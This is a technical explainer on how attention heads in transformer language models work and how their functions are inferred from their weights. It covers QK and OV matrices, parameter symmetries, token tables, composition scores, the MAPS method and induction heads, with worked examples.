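# From self-attention matrices to the functions of attention heads in transformer language models

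## What a self-attention head computes

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text and returns, for every item in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most of its parts process each position in the text separately, but self-attention carries information from one position to another. It runs in many small parallel units called attention heads. Training sets the numbers inside each head, and engineers don't assign the heads functions, yet trained heads behave quite differently from one another. For example, one copies a name from earlier in the text, another links the two halves of a split word, and a third picks out the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand, aims to derive such descriptions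 from the learned numbers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "interpretability" might become "interpret" and "ability". An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length d. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much interpretability research, d is 768. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector per token position.

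A layer usually consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any depth that vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at a position into a score for every vocabulary item, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

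The d-dimensional column vector x_i is the residual stream at position i at the input to a given attention layer. Real models rescale x_i just before the head's computation, but most theoretical treatments omit that step, as do the equations below.

### The equation

A head has four learned matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each shrink a stream vector to a much shorter vector of length d_head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small:

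q_i = W_Q x_i (the query), k_j = W_K x_j (the key), v_j = W_V x_j (the value).

The fourth, W_O, maps a vector of length d_head back up to length d.

For a position i and a position j that it might draw on, the head computes an attention score, the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the head dimension:

s_ij = q_i^T k_j / √d_head = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / √d_head = x_i^T W_QK x_j / √d_head.

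The division compensates for the number of terms in the dot product, since a dot product with more terms tends to be larger. The matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K is called the QK matrix. It need not be symmetric, so the score can be high when the vector at position 9 supplies the query and the vector at position 4 supplies the key, but not when the vectors swap roles.

A model that predicts the next token must not use tokens that come later, so a causal mask sets s_ij to minus infinity wherever j is greater than i. Softmax then turns each position's remaining scores into weights:

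A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_(k≤i) exp(s_ik).

The weights A_ij are positive and sum to one for each i. Together they form the attention pattern. Saying that a head "attends" from token i to token j means that A_ij is large.

Finally the head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by W_O. Because W_O is linear it can move inside the sum, which gives the head's output at position i:

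h_i = Σ_(j≤i) A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV matrix.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote the entire head in this form in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Later overviews, such as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), keep the same split. No one would run a model this way, because multiplying by the full W_QK and W_OV wastes a great deal of computation, but the form is conceptually useful. It separates where the head attends, which W_QK determines, from what the head writes once it attends there, which W_OV determines. The vector W_OV x_j depends only on position j, so two later positions that attend to j equally strongly receive the same contribution from it. If one records the attention pattern and holds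 it fixed, the output becomes a linear function of the stream, because all of the head's nonlinearity lies in computing the pattern. Each score multiplies one stream vector by another, and softmax then exponentiates and normalises the scores.

The original description of the transformer makes the heads of a layer look more entangled than they are. It stacks their averaged value vectors r^1, r^2, … into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the large matrix into one block per head changes nothing:

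[W_O^1 W_O^2 …] · [r^1; r^2; …] = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + …

The heads in a layer run independently, and the layer adds their outputs, so it makes sense to study one head at a time. However, the heads' effects on the model's final prediction don't necessarily add, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum.

### Only two products matter

The query and key matrices enter the equation only through W_Q^T W_K, and this leaves slack in them. Take any invertible matrix R of size d_head by d_head. Replace W_Q by R W_Q, and W_K by R^(-T) W_K, where R^(-T) is the transpose of the inverse of R. Then

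(R W_Q)^T (R^(-T) W_K) = W_Q^T R^T R^(-T) W_K = W_Q^T W_K.

The scores, and therefore the outputs, stay the same, even though all the queries and keys may have changed. Similarly, replacing W_V with S W_V and W_O with W_O S^(-1) leaves W_OV = W_O W_V unchanged for any invertible S.

In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) state a theorem for plain multi-head attention. If all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same W_QK, then two attention layers that compute the same function can differ only in such changes of basis and in the order of their heads. Almost all weight settings meet those conditions, so a layer's input-output behaviour almost always determines exactly the set of pairs (W_QK, W_OV), one per head. Rotary position encodings, which most current models use, permit fewer choices of R. In grouped-query attention, several heads share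 one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that all heads in a group must then share the same R and the same S.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that lengths and angles among queries, or among keys, are not properties of the model's function, because an equivalent set of weights gives different ones. Angles in the residual stream avoid this objection because R does not act on the stream. The objection does affect a measurement in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which studied a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper reports the cosine similarity between the head's query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities, after subtracting averages. The mean for a country and its own cities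 was −0.47. A different choice of R can change this figure, but not the sign of any underlying dot product.

Engineers often rank heads by the size of the training gradient on their weights and delete the low-ranking ones. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that this ranking can change even when the model's predictions don't. Multiplying a head's W_Q by a number c and dividing its W_K by c leaves the predictions unchanged but rescales the gradients, so the heads can be ranked in any order. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after such a rescaling was one in three. Kim also ran 14 pruning tests. In the most extreme, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning, but four of the 22 deletions differed, and the pruned versions had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. Kim imposed the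 rescalings deliberately, and the eight public models in the study were only mildly unbalanced to begin with, but even the mildest rescaling tested changed the rankings.

### Rank

W_QK and W_OV also have low rank, meaning that they act on few independent directions. In GPT-2 small, each head's W_QK is a 768-by-768 matrix, but it is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix, so its rank is at most 64. A stream vector on the key side can therefore change along at least 704 dimensions without altering any of that head's scores, and the same is true on the query side. Similarly, the input to W_OV can change along at least 704 dimensions without altering what the head writes, and everything the head writes lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

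W_Q and W_K together hold 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 numbers. The freedom to choose the matrix R accounts for 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these. The remaining 94,208 equal the number of free parameters in a 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64.

Because heads have low rank, two of them can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap, and so avoid interfering with each other. Low rank also limits what heads can compute. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* proves that a single full-rank head can represent a form of nearest-neighbour search that a layer of low-rank heads cannot approximate unless the number of heads grows exponentially with the embedding dimension. Yet a rank of 64 is still high for a person trying to interpret a head. An MLP neuron, by comparison, reads from one direction and writes to one. Luger and colleagues say heads are harder to visualise than neurons partly because of their high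 rank, and also because a head combines two different matrices and operates over a whole stretch of text.

### A head small enough to do by hand

Let the residual stream have two dimensions and the head dimension be 1. Suppose the stream vectors at three positions are

x_1 = (2, 0), x_2 = (0, 1), x_3 = (1, 0),

and the head has W_Q = [3 0], W_K = [0 1], W_V = [0 1], with W_O the column (2, 0). Multiplying out, W_QK is zero except for a 3 in its first row and second column, and W_OV is zero except for a 2 in the same place. Both have rank 1.

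At position 3 the query is 3. The keys at the three positions are 0, 1 and 0, and the square root of the head dimension is 1, so the scores are 0, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 20.09 and 1, which sum to 22.09. Dividing each by the sum gives attention weights of about 0.045, 0.909 and 0.045. The weighted average of the three stream vectors is about (0.136, 0.909). W_OV doubles the second coordinate of that average and places it in the first, which yields (1.82, 0). The model adds this to x_3, so the stream at position 3 goes from (1, 0) to (2.82, 0). The slack appears here too. With W_Q = [30 0] and W_K = [0 0.1], the query becomes 30 and the middle key 0.1, but the score is still 3.

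So the head attends to positions with a large second coordinate and adds to the first coordinate of the position that attends. The head's function depends on what these coordinates represent. If the second marks personal names and the first measures how strongly the text calls for a name, the head finds a name and strengthens the expectation of one. If the second marks opening brackets and the first tracks how deeply nested the text is, the same computation keeps a rough count of brackets. In a real model, even the coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The matrices relate directions to each other without specifying what they represent. Research on attention heads is largely about how to work out what the directions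 represent and how to tell when an interpretation is wrong.

### Three things people call a head's function

Some of the disagreement in this research comes from the word "function". It can mean a rule on tokens, such as "if the current token is 'in' and 'keep' occurred earlier, raise the probability of 'mind'". Elhage and colleagues call such rules skip-trigrams and can compute them directly from the weights of a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. In a deeper model, the residual stream that a head reads holds more than the current token, so such a rule may not exist.

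Function can also mean an operation on features. A feature, in this literature, is a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the text, such as "this is a first name" or "this is the correct answer". Networks seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly but not quite perpendicular, so a single coordinate usually mixes several. The common tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

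x ≈ b + a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + …

Here the f's are the learned directions, b is a constant vector, and nearly all of the strengths a are zero for any given x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. The reconstruction is never perfect. People or other models name the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes heads in these terms. For example, some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku score a pair of positions highly when a "first name" feature is active at the attending position and a "title preceding name" feature, as on "Aunt" or "Mr.", is active at the other.

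A head's function, in the third sense, is its role in a circuit, a set of connected model parts that together produce some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described such a circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". The paper explains this prediction with 26 heads in seven classes, named for what the heads contribute to this one task. "Name Mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "S-Inhibition" heads make them less likely to copy the name that occurs twice.

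Evidence for a head's role comes mostly from ablation, which means removing or replacing a part's output and observing what changes. A crude version sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of this method noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was passing on but preserves the information that it was passing on a name.

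A single head can have a different function in each of the three senses. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads, already known for continuing repeated phrases, instead signalled in their circuit that a name had occurred before. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels hold for the prompt under study and that they do not expect a head to play only that role elsewhere. Luger and colleagues examined heads over a broad range of text and found that their behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested.

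Researchers disagree about how to determine what a head computes. Elhage and colleagues start from the weights, holding that multiplying the right matrices together reveals what a head does. Wang and colleagues represent the view that a head's function shows only in behaviour, and that claims about it need evidence from interventions. Kamath and colleagues consider an attention pattern unexplained until one can say which features at the two positions produced it. A more radical view is that the head is the wrong unit. This view rests on attention superposition, the hypothesis that an attention layer has more units of computation than heads, with individual units spread over several heads. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports early work on this hypothesis at Anthropic. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) proposes changing the model instead of deciphering it. It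 notes that anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, but nothing ensures that the value vector contains anything a person could name, and it proposes building models in which it does.

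## The view that a head's function can be read from its weights

A head's weights determine its output for every input it could receive, including inputs that no researcher would think to test. If people could read the matrices, they wouldn't have to run the model on sample sentences and hope that the samples were representative. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, add that a study of one task may miss some of what a head does, and that a thorough study would require running the model on an enormous amount of text, perhaps all of its training data, which may not be available. They also say that the texts that activate a head can mislead whoever reads them.

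A head's matrices alone don't show what their directions represent, but a transformer's input and output both correspond to known tokens. Token embeddings enter the first layer, and scores for vocabulary items come out after the last. Reading a head's function from its weights means multiplying its matrices by whatever connects them to those embeddings and scores.

### Token tables

Write the embedding table as a matrix W_E with one column per vocabulary item, so that column a is the embedding e_a of token a. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary item, turns a stream vector into the model's final scores, called logits. Elhage and colleagues trained models with one attention layer and no MLPs. Apart from position information, a head in such a model reads only embeddings, and its output goes straight to W_U. So one can multiply all the way through:

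QK table = W_E^T W_QK W_E

OV table = W_U W_OV W_E

Both tables have a row and a column for every vocabulary item. In the QK table, the entry in row b, column a is the attention score, before scaling, when the current token is b and the earlier token is a. In the OV table, the entry in row c, column a is the amount the head adds to the logit of c when it puts all its attention on a.

Both products come from writing the whole model as a sum. If t_i is the token at position i, the logits at that position are

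W_U e_(t_i) + Σ_h Σ_(j≤i) A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h e_(t_j),

with one term for the direct route from embedding to output and one for the route through each head h. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The direct route involves only the current token, so it can hold only facts about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything that the model predicts from earlier text must come through the heads.

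One can read off a skip-trigram by choosing a source token a, then looking up the current tokens b with large QK entries and the output tokens c with large OV entries. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Other rules reflect quirks of tokenisation. A vocabulary may have a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but split the name into "R" and "alph" when it opens a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to the earlier whole name and raise the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote a very large share of their capacity to some form of copying. In these heads, the QK entries are large for source tokens that could plausibly come next, and the OV entries raise the logits of those same tokens.

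The tables also explain some otherwise puzzling mistakes. A single head has to build a three-token rule from one factor that links the source token to the current token and another that links the source token to the output. Neither factor links the current token to the output. Suppose a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and suppose the OV column for "keep" adds 2 to both "mind" and "bay". Then the head correctly adds 1.0 to "mind" after "keep ... in" and 0.8 to "bay" after "keep ... at", but it also wrongly adds 1.0 to "bay" after "keep ... in" and 0.8 to "mind" after "keep ... at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in their models. A layer can avoid the error by using two heads, one for each phrase.

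With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, however, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Every entry is labeled, but no one could keep them all in their head. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the algorithm is no mystery but no one has a summary of the contents. Single entries can also mislead. An entry may be near zero because another head already does that job, and QK entries for different current tokens aren't comparable, since softmax only compares scores from the same position.

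It may be possible to summarize the OV table, because it is the product of a 50,000-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-50,000 matrix, which together hold only 6.4 million numbers. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) suggests what those numbers may encode. It approximates the learned weights by the leading terms of the training gradient, which are combinations of a few corpus statistics: which token follows which, which tokens are interchangeable, and which share a wider context.

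### An eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues most wanted to detect copying, and they used eigenvalues to do so without reading billions of entries. A vector v is an eigenvector of a head's OV table M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. Here v is a weighted mixture of tokens, and if λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, so it tends to describe two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words, where each group raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other group.

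A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers, so a head's eigenvalues are unlikely to be overwhelmingly positive by chance. The calculation takes little compute because the non-zero eigenvalues of W_U W_O W_V W_E equal those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they read the tables by hand.

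Positive eigenvalues do not prove copying, though. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, P and Q, and the OV table

M = [−1 2; −3 4],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Yet the first column shows that attending to P lowers P's own logit by 1 and lowers Q's by 3. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (2, 3), are not perpendicular. The eigenvalues always sum to the same total as the diagonal entries, here 3, so if all of them are positive then tokens raise their own logits on average. Individual tokens may do the opposite.

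Elhage and colleagues tried other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but didn't consider any of them fully robust. Part of the problem is that "copying" is vague. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that help the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs by copying a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the tokens themselves.

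### Composition

With a second attention layer, heads can read what other heads wrote. Let e_i now stand for the embedding of the token at position i, and suppose that the first layer has a single head, which writes a_i there. The second layer then reads x_i = e_i + a_i. Leaving out the scaling, the score that a second-layer head computes for positions i and k is

x_i^T W_QK x_k = e_i^T W_QK e_k + a_i^T W_QK e_k + e_i^T W_QK a_k + a_i^T W_QK a_k.

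The term e_i^T W_QK e_k is an entry in the token table. In a_i^T W_QK e_k, the earlier head's output is part of the query, so it changes what position i attends to. This is called query composition, or Q-composition. In e_i^T W_QK a_k, the output is part of the key, so it changes which positions attend to k. This is called key composition, or K-composition. The last term involves both kinds of composition.

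Value composition, or V-composition, leaves the attention pattern alone and changes what the later head moves. When that head attends to k, it writes W_OV^2 x_k, where the superscript marks the layer. Part of this is

W_OV^2 a_k = Σ_j A^1_kj W_OV^2 W_OV^1 e_j,

so information travels from j to k and then from k to i. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has a pattern of its own, A^2 A^1, and an OV matrix of its own, W_OV^2 W_OV^1. Two heads could in principle combine to fetch the subject of the previous clause. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head in this way.

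Reading from weights alone also starts to get harder here. The vectors a_i and a_k contain the first head's attention pattern, which depends on the text. If that head nearly always attends to the previous token, one can fill in its pattern and continue the analysis, which is what makes induction heads tractable. Otherwise the term has no fixed table. The number of terms also grows quickly. With 12 heads in the first layer, each second-layer score splits into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13^12, or about 23 trillion, routes through its heads from input to output, not counting the MLPs. One cannot multiply through the MLPs because they are nonlinear, and Elhage and colleagues note that they make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

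One can still ask of any two heads whether the later one is built to read what the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues scored K-composition as

‖W_QK^2 W_OV^1‖ / (‖W_QK^2‖ ‖W_OV^1‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Transposing W_QK^2 gives the score for Q-composition, and replacing it with W_OV^2 gives the one for V-composition. In a two-layer model, they at first found only K-composition, all of it from one first-layer head. Chris Olah, one of the authors, later reported that a software bug had computed a different quantity. On the corrected figures, two of the second-layer heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. V-composition mattered little in that model. When the researchers removed every virtual head at once, the model's predictions barely got worse.

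The score weights each direction by how strongly the matrices stretch it, so a few strong directions can dominate. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) discards the strengths and compares only the subspaces that one head writes to and another reads from. Its measure is Σ cos²θ_i, where θ_1, θ_2, … are the angles between the best-aligned pairs of directions in the two subspaces. For heads of dimension 64, it ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. Two random subspaces of that size in GPT-2 small would score about 64²/768 ≈ 5.3.

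The two measures broadly agree across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among the pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which are the ones researchers would examine, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. The new measure was better at recovering known links among these pairs. For example, it gave a high score to the connection from an S-Inhibition head to a Name Mover head in the name-copying circuit of Wang and colleagues, while many of the top links under the older score joined heads with no role in that circuit. The new measure did less well on value composition, where only one of the 20 strongest links joined two heads with known roles. Another drawback is that it drops the strengths, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as one that it uses heavily. The benchmark for these comparisons is also a circuit that researchers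 found by running the model.

In a small enough model, a head's function can be read entirely from the weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a two-layer attention-only transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions. Rewriting the model's matrices in terms of tokens and positions gives a few small grids, from which one can compute the attention scores and outputs for any input. One grid has its large entries just below the diagonal, which means each position attends to the one before it.

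### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva applied the OV table to full-sized language models. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), needs no training and no runs of the model. It uses M = W_U W_OV W_E, but for most heads they first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP, because later heads never receive raw embeddings. They skip this step for heads in the first layer, which come before that MLP, and for the largest model, where the results were better without it.

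One use of MAPS starts from an operation and asks which heads perform it. The researchers represent an operation, such as naming a country's capital, by a list D of token pairs (s, t), such as (France, Paris). A head's relation score is

φ(M) = (number of pairs in D for which t is among the k largest entries of column s) / (number of pairs in D).

They set k to 10 for most relations, and to 25 for the Llama models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more variants of each word. For copying, they set k to 1, or to 3 for Llama. To find heads that suppress an answer, they applied the same score to −M. The study covered 20 relations in six models. The relations included word to first letter, country to language, verb to past tense and English to French. The models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

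A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. This is a loose sense of "implementing", since a head could qualify as a capital-city head while failing on 85% of countries. Still, random matrices rarely pass. Elhelo and Geva generated random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread as those of the real W_OV matrices. In five of the models none of these passed for any relation, and in GPT-2 xl 5 out of 1,200 did, compared with 250 trained heads. The comparison isn't exact, because the random matrices have full rank and the real ones don't, but the gap is large.

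To check the scores against the heads' behaviour when the model runs, they gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's output at the last token by W_U and checked whether "London" was among the top k tokens. This gave every head a second score, which they correlated with the one from the weights. They did this twice, once with the head forced to attend only to the word "England" and once with its normal attention.

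In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation with forced attention was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. A high correlation is expected because, with attention forced, the live calculation differs from the table mainly in what earlier layers have done to the residual stream. The result therefore shows that those changes leave the mapping mostly intact. With normal attention, which is a harder test, the correlation stayed at 0.85 for country to capital but fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for word to last letter. Some drops were larger in older models. In GPT-2 xl, the correlation for noun to pronoun fell from 0.96 to 0.68. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation for names that the tokeniser splits into several tokens was at most 0.05 lower than for single-token names.

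A correlation doesn't show that the model uses these heads, so Elhelo and Geva ranked the heads by relation score, zeroed the outputs of the top ones at the last position of the prompt, and measured accuracy on questions that require the relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from outside that group. The results below show the range of outcomes.

| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Top-ranked heads removed | Random heads removed |
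|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B | Word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Adjective to comparative | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Name copying | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Object to superclass | 119 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
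| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The capital-city result in Pythia 12B is impressive, especially because accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 0.9 when the same heads were removed. In Llama-3.1 70B, the effect is strong for copying names and weak or absent for several other relations. Other heads or the MLPs may compute those relations, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

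In Pythia 12B, only 13 heads passed the 15% threshold for the word-to-first-letter relation, but the experiment removed 150 heads. The experiment therefore tests the ranking of heads. It doesn't show that the heads MAPS classifies as first-letter heads are the ones that matter.

MAPS can also be used to describe what a given head does. Elhelo and Geva rank source tokens by how much the head stretches them, ‖W_OV e_s‖ / ‖e_s‖. They don't use the largest entries of M because tokens with long embedding vectors produce large entries whatever the head does, and because the top entries may all come from a handful of source tokens. They take the top 30 tokens in the ranking, list the five highest outputs for each, and ask GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to describe any pattern.

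Some of the lists are very clear. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another maps medical terms to the relevant part of the body, such as "retinal" to "eye" and "echocardiography" to "cardiac", although it also maps "scalp" to "brain". A head in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship". Researchers would not have thought to test for most of these relations.

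GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in the two models. Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads and found that GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. In 87% of the errors, it had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. Such errors affected about 17% of the sampled heads, so the share of heads with a real pattern that GPT-4o correctly identified is probably closer to half than to 62%.

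### What the tables leave out

In MAPS, GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, against 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Most of the heads that passed the relation threshold were also in the middle and upper layers. This is unexpected, because a token table is well justified only when the head reads embeddings and writes directly to the output. The method should therefore suit the input side of early heads and the output side of late ones, and a head in the middle of a deep model would have neither advantage. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers compute general-purpose features for later layers to use, and that these features have no translation into output tokens. Embeddings apparently remain readable well into the model, whereas early outputs don't yet correspond to tokens in the vocabulary.

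So an early head may do something definite even if its table looks like noise. Positional behaviour can't appear as a pair of tokens, and even the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues had a few heads that attended mainly by relative position. Readable tokens can also be misleading. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, read tokens off the main directions of W_OV for two heads in Pythia 6.9B. For one head, the tokens concerned places and languages, which matched the questions it affected most. The other head most affected questions about organisations, but its tokens concerned food, clothing and hobbies.

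MAPS also leaves out W_QK, so its scores don't depend on whether the head ever attends to the tokens concerned. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small (head 11 of layer 8, counting from zero) has a name-copying score of 0.88 based on its weights. When the model was run on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head's score was only 0.23. It rose to 0.92 on a prompt that listed names, each repeated after an arrow. The weights correctly indicated that the head can copy names, but whether it did so depended on the prompt. MAPS also flagged 21 name-copying heads in GPT-2 small besides the three Name Movers of Wang and colleagues, who had already identified six of the 21 as backups that take over when the main heads are missing. The rest may copy names in other settings, or may seldom attend to names in ordinary text. Elhelo and Geva leave an extension to W_QK for future work. It would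 be harder than analysing the OV side, because each attention score depends on two residual stream vectors, both altered by earlier layers.

A more basic gap is that real text produces only some of the possible stream vectors, and the head's matrices don't specify which ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran into this gap in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into a sum of rank-one pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any given text. Each piece has the form u v^T, and it outputs u scaled by the dot product of v and the stream vector x. The product u_Q^T u_K, suitably scaled and adjusted for distance, measures how strongly a query piece and a key piece interact.

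This measure identified one pair that interacts strongly at short distances. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply, as expected from the weights. But the weights alone were not enough to determine whether a pair raises or lowers the attention score. If v_Q · x is usually positive on real text and v_K · x is usually negative, a positive u_Q^T u_K lowers the score. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they "cheat slightly" and take these two signs from data. The pieces also come from data, since the method finds them by checking which parts of the weights the model can do without on actual text.

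## Induction heads, a case traced from matrices to function

If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" comes up again later, "Sally" is a good guess for the next word. An induction head applies the same pattern to tokens in general. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just reappeared, the head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, and these heads remain the most complete example of tracing a head's function from its matrices.

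A single head can't follow this rule. It has to attend to B because of the token before B, but an attention score depends only on the stream vectors at two positions, and in the first layer the vector at B contains no information about that earlier token. A head in an earlier layer has to add this information, so induction heads form only in models with at least two attention layers.

### From "A B ... A" to "B"

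Let the first A be at position p, B at p+1, and the second A at n. The superscripts "prev" and "ind" mark the matrices of the two heads.

In layer one there is a previous-token head. At nearly every position it attends to the position just before, so the large weights in its attention pattern lie one step below the diagonal. At position p+1 it therefore reads the embedding of A and adds W_OV^prev e_A to the stream, which becomes

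x_(p+1) = e_B + W_OV^prev e_A.

The added vector means "the token before this one was A". It has to point in a different direction from e_A, or later layers couldn't distinguish the token after A from A itself.

The induction head is in layer two. At position n its query comes from e_A, and the score it gives to position p+1 includes the term

e_A^T W_QK^ind W_OV^prev e_A.

This is K-composition, since the earlier head's output enters through the key. The same calculation for every pair of tokens gives a table,

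W_E^T W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E,

whose entry in row b, column a is the score that a position gains when the current token is b and the token before that position is a. To match like with like, the table should be close to diagonal, with large entries where a and b are the same token and small ones elsewhere. B plays no part in this match, so it works even if A and B never occurred together in training.

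The head now attends to p+1 and writes W_OV^ind x_(p+1) at position n. The useful part is W_OV^ind e_B, and its effect on the logits is the B column of the OV table W_U W_OV^ind W_E. That table should also be close to diagonal, so that attending to B raises the logit of B rather than that of another token.

For example, take the text START A B C A, where START is an opening marker. Suppose the diagonal entries of the matching table are 5 after scaling, and everything else that feeds into the scores is zero. At the last A, the position holding B scores 5 and the other four score 0. B's attention weight is then e^5 / (e^5 + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4, or about 0.97. If the diagonal entries of the OV table are 10 and the rest are zero, the head adds 9.7 to the logit of B and less than 0.2 to any other. But in a text of 1,000 tokens, a matching entry of 5 would give B only 13% of the attention. An entry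 of about 10 would raise that to 96%.

Elhage and colleagues checked both tables with their eigenvalue test. Every induction head in their model had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for matching and for copying. They had selected these heads for strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, because a strong link between two heads can have either sign. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right tokens even though knowing which words usually go together was no help. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the start marker and do almost nothing.

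In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restated the circuit in terms of features. For each feature X, the feature prev(X) is active when X was present one token earlier, and the feature say(X) pushes the model to produce an output that would activate X. The previous-token head's W_OV maps X to prev(X). The induction head's W_QK pairs X on the query side with prev(X) on the key side, and its W_OV maps X to say(X). Each of these three maps is close to diagonal if one lists the features in the same order on both sides. Token embeddings roughly stand in for the X features, and the rows of W_U for the say(X) features, which explains why the token tables worked in small models.

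Olah's version is a conceptual note without measurements, but it makes two extensions easy to see. A head can match on longer stretches by also pairing "Y came one token back" on the query side with "Y came two tokens back" on the key side. X could also be a topic, a grammatical role or a sound instead of a token.

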